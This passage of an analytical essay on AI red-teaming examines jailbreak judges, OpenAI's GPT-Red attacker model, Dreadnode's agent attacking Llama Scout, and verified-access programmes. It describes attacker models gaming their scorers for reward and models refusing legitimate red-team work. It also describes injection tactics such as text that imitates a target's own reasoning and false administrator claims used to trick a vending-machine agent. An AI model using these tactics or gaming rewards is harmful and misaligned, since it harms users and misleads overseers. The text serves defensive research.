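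The automated attacks of 2024 had three limits: they ran with default settings, nobody had adapted them to the defences, and they sent only one message. Nasr and colleagues removed the first two limits. One of their 12 defences, Circuit Breakers, uses the same technique as RR. In 2024, the six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of requests against RR. In 2025, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% against Circuit Breakers. The two studies used different judges and budgets, but these are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

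The attacks of Nasr and colleagues still didn't hold conversations with the target. Their trained attacker made five attempts in a session, but each was a new text. Other researchers had already automated multi-turn attacks by 2024. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the one closest to their own setup, only because its code wasn't public, so their single-message limit reflected the software available to them. They also stress that people cost orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

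### When the judge model is wrong

An attacker model that learns from a score can raise the score without breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where their attacker model got high scores from plain repetition, which revealed nothing about the defence. They checked all of the attacks by hand to keep such cases out of their results. Even in the competition, where a program could check what the agent had done, the check sometimes failed and human judges had to decide appeals.

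GPT-4o, the judge in the Scale AI study, often accepted answers that were incomplete or unrelated to the request when it assessed automated attacks. It also rejected 6% to 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. Relying on GPT-4o alone would have made the gap between human and automated attacks look smaller than it was.

Li and colleagues say they counted an automated attack as successful only if a human reviewer agreed with GPT-4o. However, their published automated success rates for RR, LAT and DERTA correspond to a total of exactly 464 successes, the same number they say GPT-4o had flagged before the review. Unless 464 is the number left after the review, the published rates don't reflect the review and are too high. The human lead would then be even larger than the published rates show.

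A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are real successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would flag about 117 answers and the chat model with the lowest recall about 7, so the choice of judge could make the same attack look very effective or almost harmless.

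The style of an answer can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes of style alone could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered harmful answers to deceive the judges, some judges classified every one as safe.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that draws 1,000 independent answers to a request has a 63% chance of being counted as a success even when the target model never gives any real help. *Best-of-N*, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, can draw up to 10,000 answers.

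*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. Its researchers collected answers from four models under five kinds of attack, kept those that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that the most harmless ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.

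The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labelled answers and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This test was harder than what most judges face, because every answer in it had already fooled or convinced another judge, and it contained none of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result therefore applies only to difficult answers, but these determine whether an attack looks successful.

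Human labels have limits too. People in that study rated whether the model had tried to comply, so they could label instructions as harmful even if the instructions would never work. Such ratings are a reasonable test of whether a model's refusal training failed, but they don't measure how dangerous an answer is.

Both 2026 papers recommend multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. It doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. For that, the result also has to be divided by recall:

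corrected rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall

If a judge with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 reports a rate of 40%, the true rate is 64%, whereas correcting for precision alone would give 32%. Precision and recall also have to be measured on the attack and target model under test, since a judge that does well on one model's answers may do badly on another's.

To estimate recall, people have to read answers that the judge did not flag, which is tedious because most are refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled none of these, to save its budget for the disputed cases. Li and colleagues read 100 at random and found no missed successes. However, a sample of 100 with no misses is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which could mean more than 100 unnoticed successful attacks among the roughly 3,900 automated answers that GPT-4o had judged harmless.

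## GPT-Red, an attacker model trained by OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model trained to find prompt injections, which it was using to make its own products harder to attack. The search algorithm that Nasr and colleagues compared with several hundred people started from scratch on each scenario, whereas GPT-Red improved through training. That training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

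OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran and reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). By OpenAI's count, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%. The two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing, though GPT-Red is probably a very capable attacker.

### One round of training

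GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and practised on other OpenAI models. In each round, a target model works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web, sorting email or fixing a program. The training software pauses the target when it is about to read something from outside, like a search result. The software then gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the target send private data to a stranger, and GPT-Red writes the text that the target will read next.

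OpenAI made most of these exercises from tasks it already used to train its products. When it trains a product to do something new, it can convert the new tasks into attack exercises in the same way.

The rules are meant to match what a real attacker could do. GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, and it usually sees only the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. For example, it can rewrite a web page but not the search engine that found the page. It can't change the files where users keep standing instructions for their agents.

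GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack before submitting a final version, and only the final version counts towards its reward. It saves a draft in a file and sends it to the target through a software tool, which returns the target's response, scores from judge models and often the probability that the target assigned to each word. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again, or write a short program that tests many versions at once. A real attacker could also test drafts on the same commercial model but would rarely get this much information.

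Programs and judge models then check that the submitted attack obeys the rules, including any limits on format and length. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. Without such checks, an attacker model may learn to exploit the scoring instead of the target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment at Nvidia in which the scoring program counted any computer code as malware. The attacker model learned to ask for a vaguely described script and collected rewards for answers that may have been harmless. OpenAI inspected its own checks and considered them highly effective, but reports no error rate.

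If the attack passes, the software inserts it and lets the target continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. If the target earned rewards for resistance alone, it could learn to ignore everything it read, which would make it safe but useless. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

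GPT-Red also practises jailbreaks, though less often. A judge model scores how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and GPT-Red learns to raise that score while the target learns to lower it. For jailbreaks, one additional filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, and another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

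OpenAI tested parts of this design in smaller experiments. In one, an attacker model with no special training either made separate attempts or used the tool to make successive revisions, with the same number of queries for each method. The revisions succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries.

In another experiment, an attacker and a target trained together. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new tactic and fell when the target learned to resist it. Targets trained this way became more resistant than targets trained against an unchanging attacker, even one that could rehearse. Later versions of the attacker also did better against almost every version of the target, so the attacker had not just learned the quirks of the latest target.

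### Why attacks grow alike

When OpenAI's attacker models trained against a single target, they often settled on one narrow class of attack, much as the attacker model of Perez and colleagues had in 2022. This happens because an attacker model earns the most reward by always using its most successful attack. If attack A works on the target 80% of the time and attack B works 60% of the time, the model tends to settle on A, and once it uses only A, it learns nothing more about B.

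Now suppose there are two targets, and A works only on the first and B only on the second, at the same rates as before. An attacker that always uses A succeeds 40% of the time on average. One that first identifies its target and then picks the right attack succeeds 70% of the time.

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many targets, including models resistant to different kinds of attack. In an early run with nine targets, attacks devised for one target did not always work on the others, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had adapted to each. Chance may account for some of those failures, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model. OpenAI also describes GPT-Red's attacks as strongly diverse, but it bases this on reading them, and the paper reports no measurement of diversity.

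Other researchers have measured attack diversity in smaller models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a common method of training an attacker and a target together "tends to collapse attack diversity", which may leave the target less resistant to unfamiliar attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the loss of diversity with two freely available models. In each of three runs, training updated the attacker 24 times and the target 12 times.

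Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for every harmful request. A successful attack scored 1 and a failed one 0, and the training method compared each score with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

Here r is the attack's own score. Training makes similar attacks more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These numbers are the same whether the four successes are four different tactics or four rewordings of one. The formula does not reward variety, and training more often reinforces tactics that already succeed more often than the rest.

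To measure diversity, Tava used a model that converts each attack into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. Comparing this with the untrained attacker gives a simple ratio:

diversity retained = average distance after training ÷ average distance before training

In the three runs, the diversity of the attacks ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its starting value, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value within two updates, so a very short test would have found the opposite effect.

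Part of the decline occurs because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the ratios were between 0.68 and 0.72.

The mix of tactics changed as well. Fictional or hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. By the end, 79% of the successes in the first run used this framing, but those in the third run were still spread over four main tactics, none accounting for more than 32%. Both runs had nearly the same diversity ratio, so a low ratio means that the texts have become more alike, but the attacker may still have several tactics left.

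Tava stopped the training early, partly because of cost, after seeing that the ratios had fallen. Stopping then may make the result look more reliable than it is. The attacker also faced only one small target, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's remedy of using many targets.

Padmakumar and colleagues found a much smaller loss of diversity. Their training raised the attacker model's success rate from 34% to 85% on goals it had practised, and from 21% to 29% on new ones. The untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. The attacks may have stayed varied because the attacker received a specific example and a suggested disguise with every goal, whereas Tava let the model choose its tactics. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report a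 17.8% gain on one measure of diversity, using a single model that played both attacker and target.

A developer can also reward variety directly. In 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a similar reward with mixed results. In one set-up it increased both diversity and success on new goals, but in another the training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, a reader can't infer GPT-Red's diversity from its success rate or from the behaviour of other attacker models.

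### The comparison with people

The competition that OpenAI used for its comparison ran for three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, and they knew exactly which harmful action the text had to trigger. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded. The table compares their conditions with GPT-Red's.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red in OpenAI's test |
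|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 464 people of varying experience; the 50 most active did about 88% of the work | One model with very large-scale training in prompt injection |
| Target | A free choice of 13 models under false names | GPT-5.1 |
| Feedback | The agent's response to each attempt, and a verdict on request | The target's response, judge scores and often word probabilities |
| Attempts | Repeated; GPT-5.1 received fewer than any other model | Repeated; OpenAI states no limit |
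| Time | Three weeks in all, with GPT-5.1 available only in the last round | Not reported |
| Success | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, a final answer that concealed it | The harmful action; OpenAI mentions no concealment |

Having to conceal their attacks may have more than halved the number of successes people achieved. On the more resistant models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the concealment check on the agent's final answer. The organisers had also switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI used a high reasoning setting when it later repeated the exercise on a series of models. If it did so here too, the human attacks were tested on a different configuration of the model from the one used in the competition.

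The meaning of the 13% is also unclear. OpenAI's blog post describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper calls them average attack success rates. The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one participant beat GPT-5.1, because that share is at least 35%. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario for later testing. They kept 109 that had worked on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 appeared in no more than 37.

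The true share is probably higher, because the same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a minimum of 5 scenarios, and participants beat that model on 13.

The 13% can't be the competition's success rate per attempt either, because that was 8.5% or less for every model. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI reran texts from the competition in its own copy of the scenarios. Participants may have written many of those texts for other models. The 13% would then be the success rate of an average human text, while the 84% would be the success rate of texts that GPT-Red had already tested on the model it was attacking.

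OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 fit this explanation. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's extra training, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote one attack per scenario without access to the target. Its success rate rose substantially when it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red's was higher still. Much of the gap between GPT-Red and the participants may therefore come from the chance to test and revise attacks. Participants had that chance during the competition, but replaying their old attacks against a new target doesn't measure how well they could adapt to it.

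The scoring here seems to have favoured the program, whereas in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues it favoured people, since a success by any participant counted for the whole group. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to give experienced red-teamers the same target, tool and number of queries as the program, then score both by the same rule.

OpenAI's paper warns in a footnote that the competition result does not make GPT-Red "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not considered. People also designed every scenario in the competition, so it tested only how well each side wrote attacks for goals that someone else had chosen.

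Some people were also using GPT-Red's best-known discovery at around the time the model found it, whoever had the idea first. OpenAI says that an early version of the model found a new class of injection, in which the inserted text imitates the target's own reasoning, and acknowledges that another research group found it at about the same time. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition attempts into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 submissions.

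Other tests give better evidence that GPT-Red can cope with unfamiliar systems. OpenAI had it attack an AI-run vending machine, built by the company Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent running the machine and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and says new safeguards are being tested.

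In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent three times in each of ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to advance. Because both models could query the target, this test isolates the effect of GPT-Red's training better than the comparison with people, though it covers only ten scenarios.

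### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to train other models. It used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, its newest model that July. It had already used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red to train several earlier models. OpenAI used the less successful half of one set of attacks for training and kept the more successful half for testing. GPT-5.6 did better than its predecessors on every test OpenAI reports, but its failure rate varied greatly between tests.

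| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, across many tasks | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| A collection of direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |

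In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6's failure rate on these attacks depends heavily on which ones are counted. The lowest rate, 0.05% (one in 2,000), comes from the blog post and is an average over all of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. On the collection of direct injections that imitate reasoning, GPT-5.6 failed about once in 24 attempts. That rate is about 80 times higher, but far below the roughly 95% for GPT-5.1 on the same collection.

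The figure of under 4% is a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84% of scenarios to calculate how much safer GPT-5.6 is. OpenAI also ran this test without its products' extra safeguards, so real attacks should succeed less often.

A more basic problem is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A low success rate for GPT-Red shows that the target has learned to resist this particular attacker, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. The replayed human attacks are a weak check because they are a fixed list of the kind Nasr and colleagues found misleading. Tests using attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI held back from training are more informative. They include agentic coding, which OpenAI left out of GPT-5.6's attack training entirely. On the worst of these tests, nearly half the attacks still worked.

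OpenAI says that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities. If so, it avoided the main drawback of the PIGuard filter.

OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several turns and content-policy jailbreaks. People did especially well at the last two in the experiment by Li and colleagues. OpenAI's results are mostly about prompt injection and give little reason to expect the same lead on other kinds of attack. OpenAI also trained the attacker and the targets, made most of the tests and scored the results itself.

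### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. The company says this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into the model away from real attackers while still making its products more resistant to attack. The argument has some force because, by OpenAI's account, GPT-Red can break nearly every model it has faced up to GPT-5.5, so products still running on those models would be at risk if GPT-Red became public.

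Other companies' models would probably be at risk too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and tried them on the others. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker trained against OpenAI's most resistant models may therefore produce attacks that work on many other models, including those whose developers have no similar attacker to train against.

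Withholding GPT-Red doesn't keep the method from others, however, because OpenAI has published a detailed description of the training. Tava trained small attacker models with public software and data, using one high-end graphics processor for each job, but those attackers beat only a small target. Matching GPT-Red would require a model as good as GPT-5.5 and an enormous amount of computing power, so withholding it may delay well-funded attackers and stop most others.

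Good-faith testers outside OpenAI can't repeat the comparison between GPT-Red and people, check how varied GPT-Red's attacks are, or test whether GPT-5.6 resists them as well as OpenAI says. If they find a flaw in an OpenAI model, they also can't know whether GPT-Red found it months earlier.

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models get a more resistant model but can't use GPT-Red themselves. They might want to, because testing the model alone might never reveal that a safeguard is missing elsewhere in the system. For example, the vending machine's agent believed a false claim that a message came from a trusted administrator, a mistake that a developer could prevent by checking identities outside the model.

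The paper includes eight randomly chosen attacks, each with the responses of an older model and of GPT-5.6, and a few short examples of GPT-Red rehearsing. These show students what a finished attack looks like. But OpenAI has not published most of the failed drafts, the target's responses to them or the revisions that followed, which would teach students more about why an attack fails. It is not known whether access would help. Padmakumar and colleagues hope to study whether a trained attacker model lets human red-teamers explore a wider range of a system's behaviour, but have not yet done so.

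Some other developers release their attack tools openly, and others release only part of their work. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 of their attacks, all of which had worked on an openly available Qwen model and on no closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set of attacks to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

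OpenAI could do something similar by letting an outside institute run GPT-Red on chosen systems without handing over the model. The institute could then check GPT-Red's results independently, at much less risk than a public release. This arrangement would do little for learners, who would still see only what the institute chose to publish.

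## The Llama Scout test, in which one operator directed an attack agent

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, gives users of its platform an AI agent that plans and carries out attacks on request. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test in which an operator used this agent to attack Llama Scout, a model from Meta. The operator stated goals in plain language and wrote no code. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals, with a reported success rate of 85%.

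### What the agent did and what the operator did

An operator tells the agent which model to attack and what harmful answer to seek. The agent, itself a language model, chooses attack methods from a catalogue of more than 45, writes a Python program that uses them, runs it and collects the results. The operator can then ask it to try another method or to concentrate on goals where the target partly complied. The catalogue has since grown to more than 100 methods, according to Dreadnode's *Quickstart*.

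The agent used three methods against Llama Scout. In Crescendo, the attacker model holds a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. Li and colleagues had to leave this method out of their 2024 comparison. The other two try several candidate prompts, drop the weak ones and develop the rest. The agent combined these methods with four ways of disguising a request, including translation and role-play, and also ran them with no disguise.

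| Task | The agent and its models | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Could suggest methods | Named the target and the goals |
| Writing attacks | Chose methods, wrote the program and the prompts | Could ask for changes in plain language |
| Reading answers | Scored the answers | Could open any exchange |
| Judging harm | Set a severity from the score and the type of goal | Could overrule any rating |
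| Reporting | Filed the findings and matched them to security standards | Could edit and export them |

The agent also did the programming, whereas people who wanted to automate an attack on Crucible had to write or adapt a script. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that handing over this work lets operators apply their expertise to strategic decisions about what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept.

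This test didn't require much strategy from the operator, though. The goals came from Dreadnode's datasets of harmful-content and bias requests, so the operator didn't have to think of any. Some knowledge may still help, because the paper's sample instruction specifies the attack method and the number of rounds. A newcomer could ask the agent to recommend a method but would have little basis for questioning its choice.

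The three-hour run produced 573 findings, each a record of an apparent weakness with its evidence attached. An operator who spent all three hours reading would have had about 19 seconds for each. The paper describes the operator reviewing results but doesn't report how many findings the operator reviewed or how many ratings they changed.

### What the 85% counts

The platform sorted the 674 attacks into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the attacks, and full and partial jailbreaks together made up 62.5%.

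The 85% seems to come from a looser count. The judge model scored each attack from 0 to 1, and the severity table lists the 573 findings that scored at least 0.3, which are 85% of 674. Of these, 421 scored at least 0.5, which is exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152 were therefore almost certainly refusals that the judge scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

The success rates for individual methods must be counted in yet another way, because the paper gives 100% for two methods and 96% for the third, which cannot average 85%. Each rate may be the share of goals on which the method worked at least once, under any disguise.

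Comparisons between disguises are uncertain too. Running every method on all 68 goals, with each disguise and with none, would have taken 1,020 attacks, so the agent ran only about two-thirds of the combinations. If it tried some disguises mostly on easier goals, those disguises would look more effective than they are.

An "attack" here is also a series of attempts. The agent made 7,727 attempts, about 11 for each attack and 114 for each goal. Dreadnode's *Case Study*, a smaller walkthrough, shows how much the success rate depends on whether attacks or individual attempts are counted. Its title names Llama Scout, but its commands target Llama 3.3 70B. Four of five versions of an attack worked, which Dreadnode reports as an 80% success rate. However, the agent made 75 attempts, 70 of them on the version that never worked, so at most 5 in 75 (under 7%) succeeded. Dreadnode nevertheless tells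 new users that an 80% rate of this kind means 80% of trials jailbroke the target.

The Llama Scout test had no control for plain repetition. Even without a disguise, attacks reportedly succeeded 80% of the time, but the attacker model was still revising its prompts. Repetition alone can produce a high success rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. A useful control would have sent each request to Llama Scout unaltered about 114 times.

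Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. This could inflate the results, because the attacker model revises its prompts to get higher scores from a judge with the same blind spots. One printed answer suggests that the scoring was generous. Dheekonda and colleagues label it production-grade malware, and it has the top score of 1.0, but as printed it is only a short piece of code and a description of what a complete version would do. Without human labels for a sample of the answers, nobody can measure the judge's precision and recall or correct the success rate.

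Llama Scout was not a hard target either. Help Net Security points out that it is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours" also lacks a measured comparison, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time anyone doing the same job by hand. They say a full assessment, with every method and category of harm, takes days. They didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's either. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends heavily on context and at attacking new kinds of system. The test used known methods and listed goals on a chat model, Llama Scout, which left little room for an expert to show these strengths.

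### When the assisting model refuses

A test like this needs models to plan the attack, write the prompts and judge the answers, and any of them may refuse. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the planning model has sometimes declined to set up a legitimate test because it treated the operator's goal as harmful. Models with stricter safety training refuse in this way on subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

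That is why he and his colleagues chose a Kimi model as attacker and judge. In its instructions for new users, Dreadnode similarly uses Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and GLM-5.2, from another developer, to write and judge the attacks. Testers may therefore pick an attacker model because it will write attacks, even if another would be more skilled.

Refusals also leave gaps in testing where a failure would do the most damage. According to Dheekonda, Dreadnode has yet to finish comprehensive tests on child safety and on those weapons. Even in a finished test, the target looks more resistant than it is if the program records an attacker model's refusals to write prompts as failed attacks. Testers can avoid this by counting these refusals separately.

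The case for refusing to write adversarial prompts is that a model receives only text and can't check who wrote it. One of the most successful disguises in the Llama Scout test was a false claim to be an AI safety researcher, with a reported success rate of 100%. A model that helped everyone who claimed to be a red-teamer would have the same weakness. A prompt it wrote for a real test would also work for someone who was pretending to run one.

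Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, accept part of this. When they test models at Scale AI, they score each request by what the user asks for and ignore any profession the user claims. But they also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. They argue that most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker who is refused can switch to a more permissive model.

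They have some evidence for the second point. In September 2026 they sent 1,849 prompts written by people to six models and used a judge model to identify answers that were both offensive in purpose and specific enough to use. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. All the closed models from leading developers did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

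Switching to the permissive model still has drawbacks for an attacker, since even that model gave no usable answer to more than half of the prompts, and it may be less capable than the model that refused. Scale also sells this kind of testing.

Oathout and colleagues limit their argument to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same tools. On most other dangerous subjects, they say, most people who ask for details shouldn't have them, so refusing by default does little harm. Red-teamers who test for weapons advice are among the few exceptions, but a model can't distinguish them from other people who ask.

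### Verified access

Developers can instead check a tester's identity outside the conversation and relax the model's refusals for those who pass. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access depends on knowing who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

OpenAI shows the effect with two requests. The first is for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user but writes the program for an approved defender. The second is to run that program against a live system. GPT-5.5 refuses both users, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group with stricter checks, carries out the request.

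OpenAI now runs such access under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* serves a similar purpose.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Blue and Red | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| Individuals | Blue, with a few exceptions | Defense only |
| Offensive testing | Red, for approved organisations | Red Team, for organisations with up to 75 approved users |
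| Work for clients | Not under this programme | Needs a separate approval |
| Remaining safeguards | Some refusals continue | Some refusals continue, and Anthropic retains data, with exemptions |

Both companies require permission to test other people's systems. Anthropic's Specialized level covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and the company reviews applications for it with the US government. Organisations at the Red Team level must run background checks and meet security requirements such as phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its reasons for turning applicants away include being unable to confirm who they are and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use.

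These checks address the main argument for refusing, but they shut out some legitimate testers. A skilled independent researcher can't apply for the offensive level at either company, and approval for Blue doesn't relax refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. For Red Team access, Anthropic asks a small testing firm that lacks an industry accreditation to provide a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates and evidence of recent work, none of which a student who wants to learn would have.

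The programmes also leave out much of AI red-teaming. The two companies list only cybersecurity uses, such as penetration testing and malware analysis. They do not list testing whether an AI model gives advice on self-harm or weapons, the subjects on which Dheekonda met refusals. A tester who met refusals on those subjects would still have to use a less restricted model.

Extending verified access to those subjects would help with coverage, but an identity check only controls who runs the test, not what they later publish.

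### Publishing answers, prompts and attack programs

The appendix to the Llama Scout paper contains the model's answers to eight requests, on subjects including malware, stalking, suicide and toxic gas. The paper says these examples support reproducibility and help researchers reduce such failures. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication, and that the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration". He hadn't checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

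Coordinated disclosure would have given Meta time to respond. But Meta can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a fix would mostly protect those who install a new version. Companies that host the model could have added filters in the meantime.

However, printed instructions for self-harm are as dangerous to a vulnerable reader after Meta fixes the model as before. A waiting period protects people from prompts that still work on a model, but it doesn't make a harmful answer safer, so researchers have to decide whether to print the answer at all.

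The best argument for printing answers is that readers can check the scores. Readers of the malware example can see that its top score looks too high, which they couldn't learn from a success rate. But researchers could get most of this benefit by removing the usable details from the printed answers and showing the complete versions to a few outside reviewers. Another defence is that the printed material may add little to what a determined person could already find. This defence is weakest for material on suicide and self-harm, which can hurt readers who weren't looking for it.

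The Llama Scout paper prints answers for all eight of its examples but omits four of the prompts for brevity. Scale did nearly the opposite in 2024, when Li and colleagues released their red-teamers' prompts and removed the models' answers.

Before releasing their data, Li and colleagues had lawyers check it against US export controls and showed it, along with their findings, to the teams whose defences they had broken. They had explicit permission for any attacks on proprietary models. Researchers must apply for the data and may not use it commercially.

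Li and colleagues argue that the release adds little risk because many other collections of handwritten jailbreaks already circulate. This argument is reasonable for common tactics but less convincing for the whole dataset, because the prompts came from experienced red-teamers and were probably better than most of what was already public. An application form discourages casual misuse, but it can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

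Developers can train models to refuse published prompts, researchers can test new defences against them, and beginners can see how a successful conversation developed. The prompts also lose much of their value to attackers once developers have trained against them. But disclosing a prompt to one company doesn't protect everyone, because it may keep working on other models, as many did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

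A program that writes new prompts stays useful for longer. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a generator from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers give an attacker model a written policy that defines a category of harm, with no human advice on tactics, and ask it for thousands of prompts. They then collect five answers to each prompt from the target model and keep the prompts for which a judge model marks all five as harmful. In a stronger version, they also train the attacker model on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts to prefer the successful ones.

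The paper reports success rates of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both now old models. Each rate is the share of 200 goals for which at least one of 30 prompts worked. The researchers had chosen those 30 by first testing 1,000 candidates on smaller open models.

In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting a prompt as successful only if it drew five harmful answers out of five. Training raised the share of generated prompts that succeeded from 21.1% to 56.2% but slightly reduced variety, from about 196 topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts to 182. When they removed near-duplicates from a larger set of training examples and also rewarded natural wording, the success rate was 48.4% and the number of topics rose to 321. Developers can therefore improve both a generator's success rate and its variety by choosing the training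 examples carefully.

They also tested whether safety training would make the attacker model obsolete. In each of two rounds, they trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked, then trained the attacker model on the improved target. The attacker model's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%. Without any attack training, its success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. Two rounds on one small model don't show what a large developer could achieve, but the target was still far from safe after it had learned to refuse every attack it was shown.

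Hu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can repeat the results and small developers can test their models without a team of expert red-teamers. People with bad intentions can also use it to attack models without that expertise. Coordinated disclosure offers little protection, since a generator doesn't correspond to a single flaw that a company could fix before a deadline.

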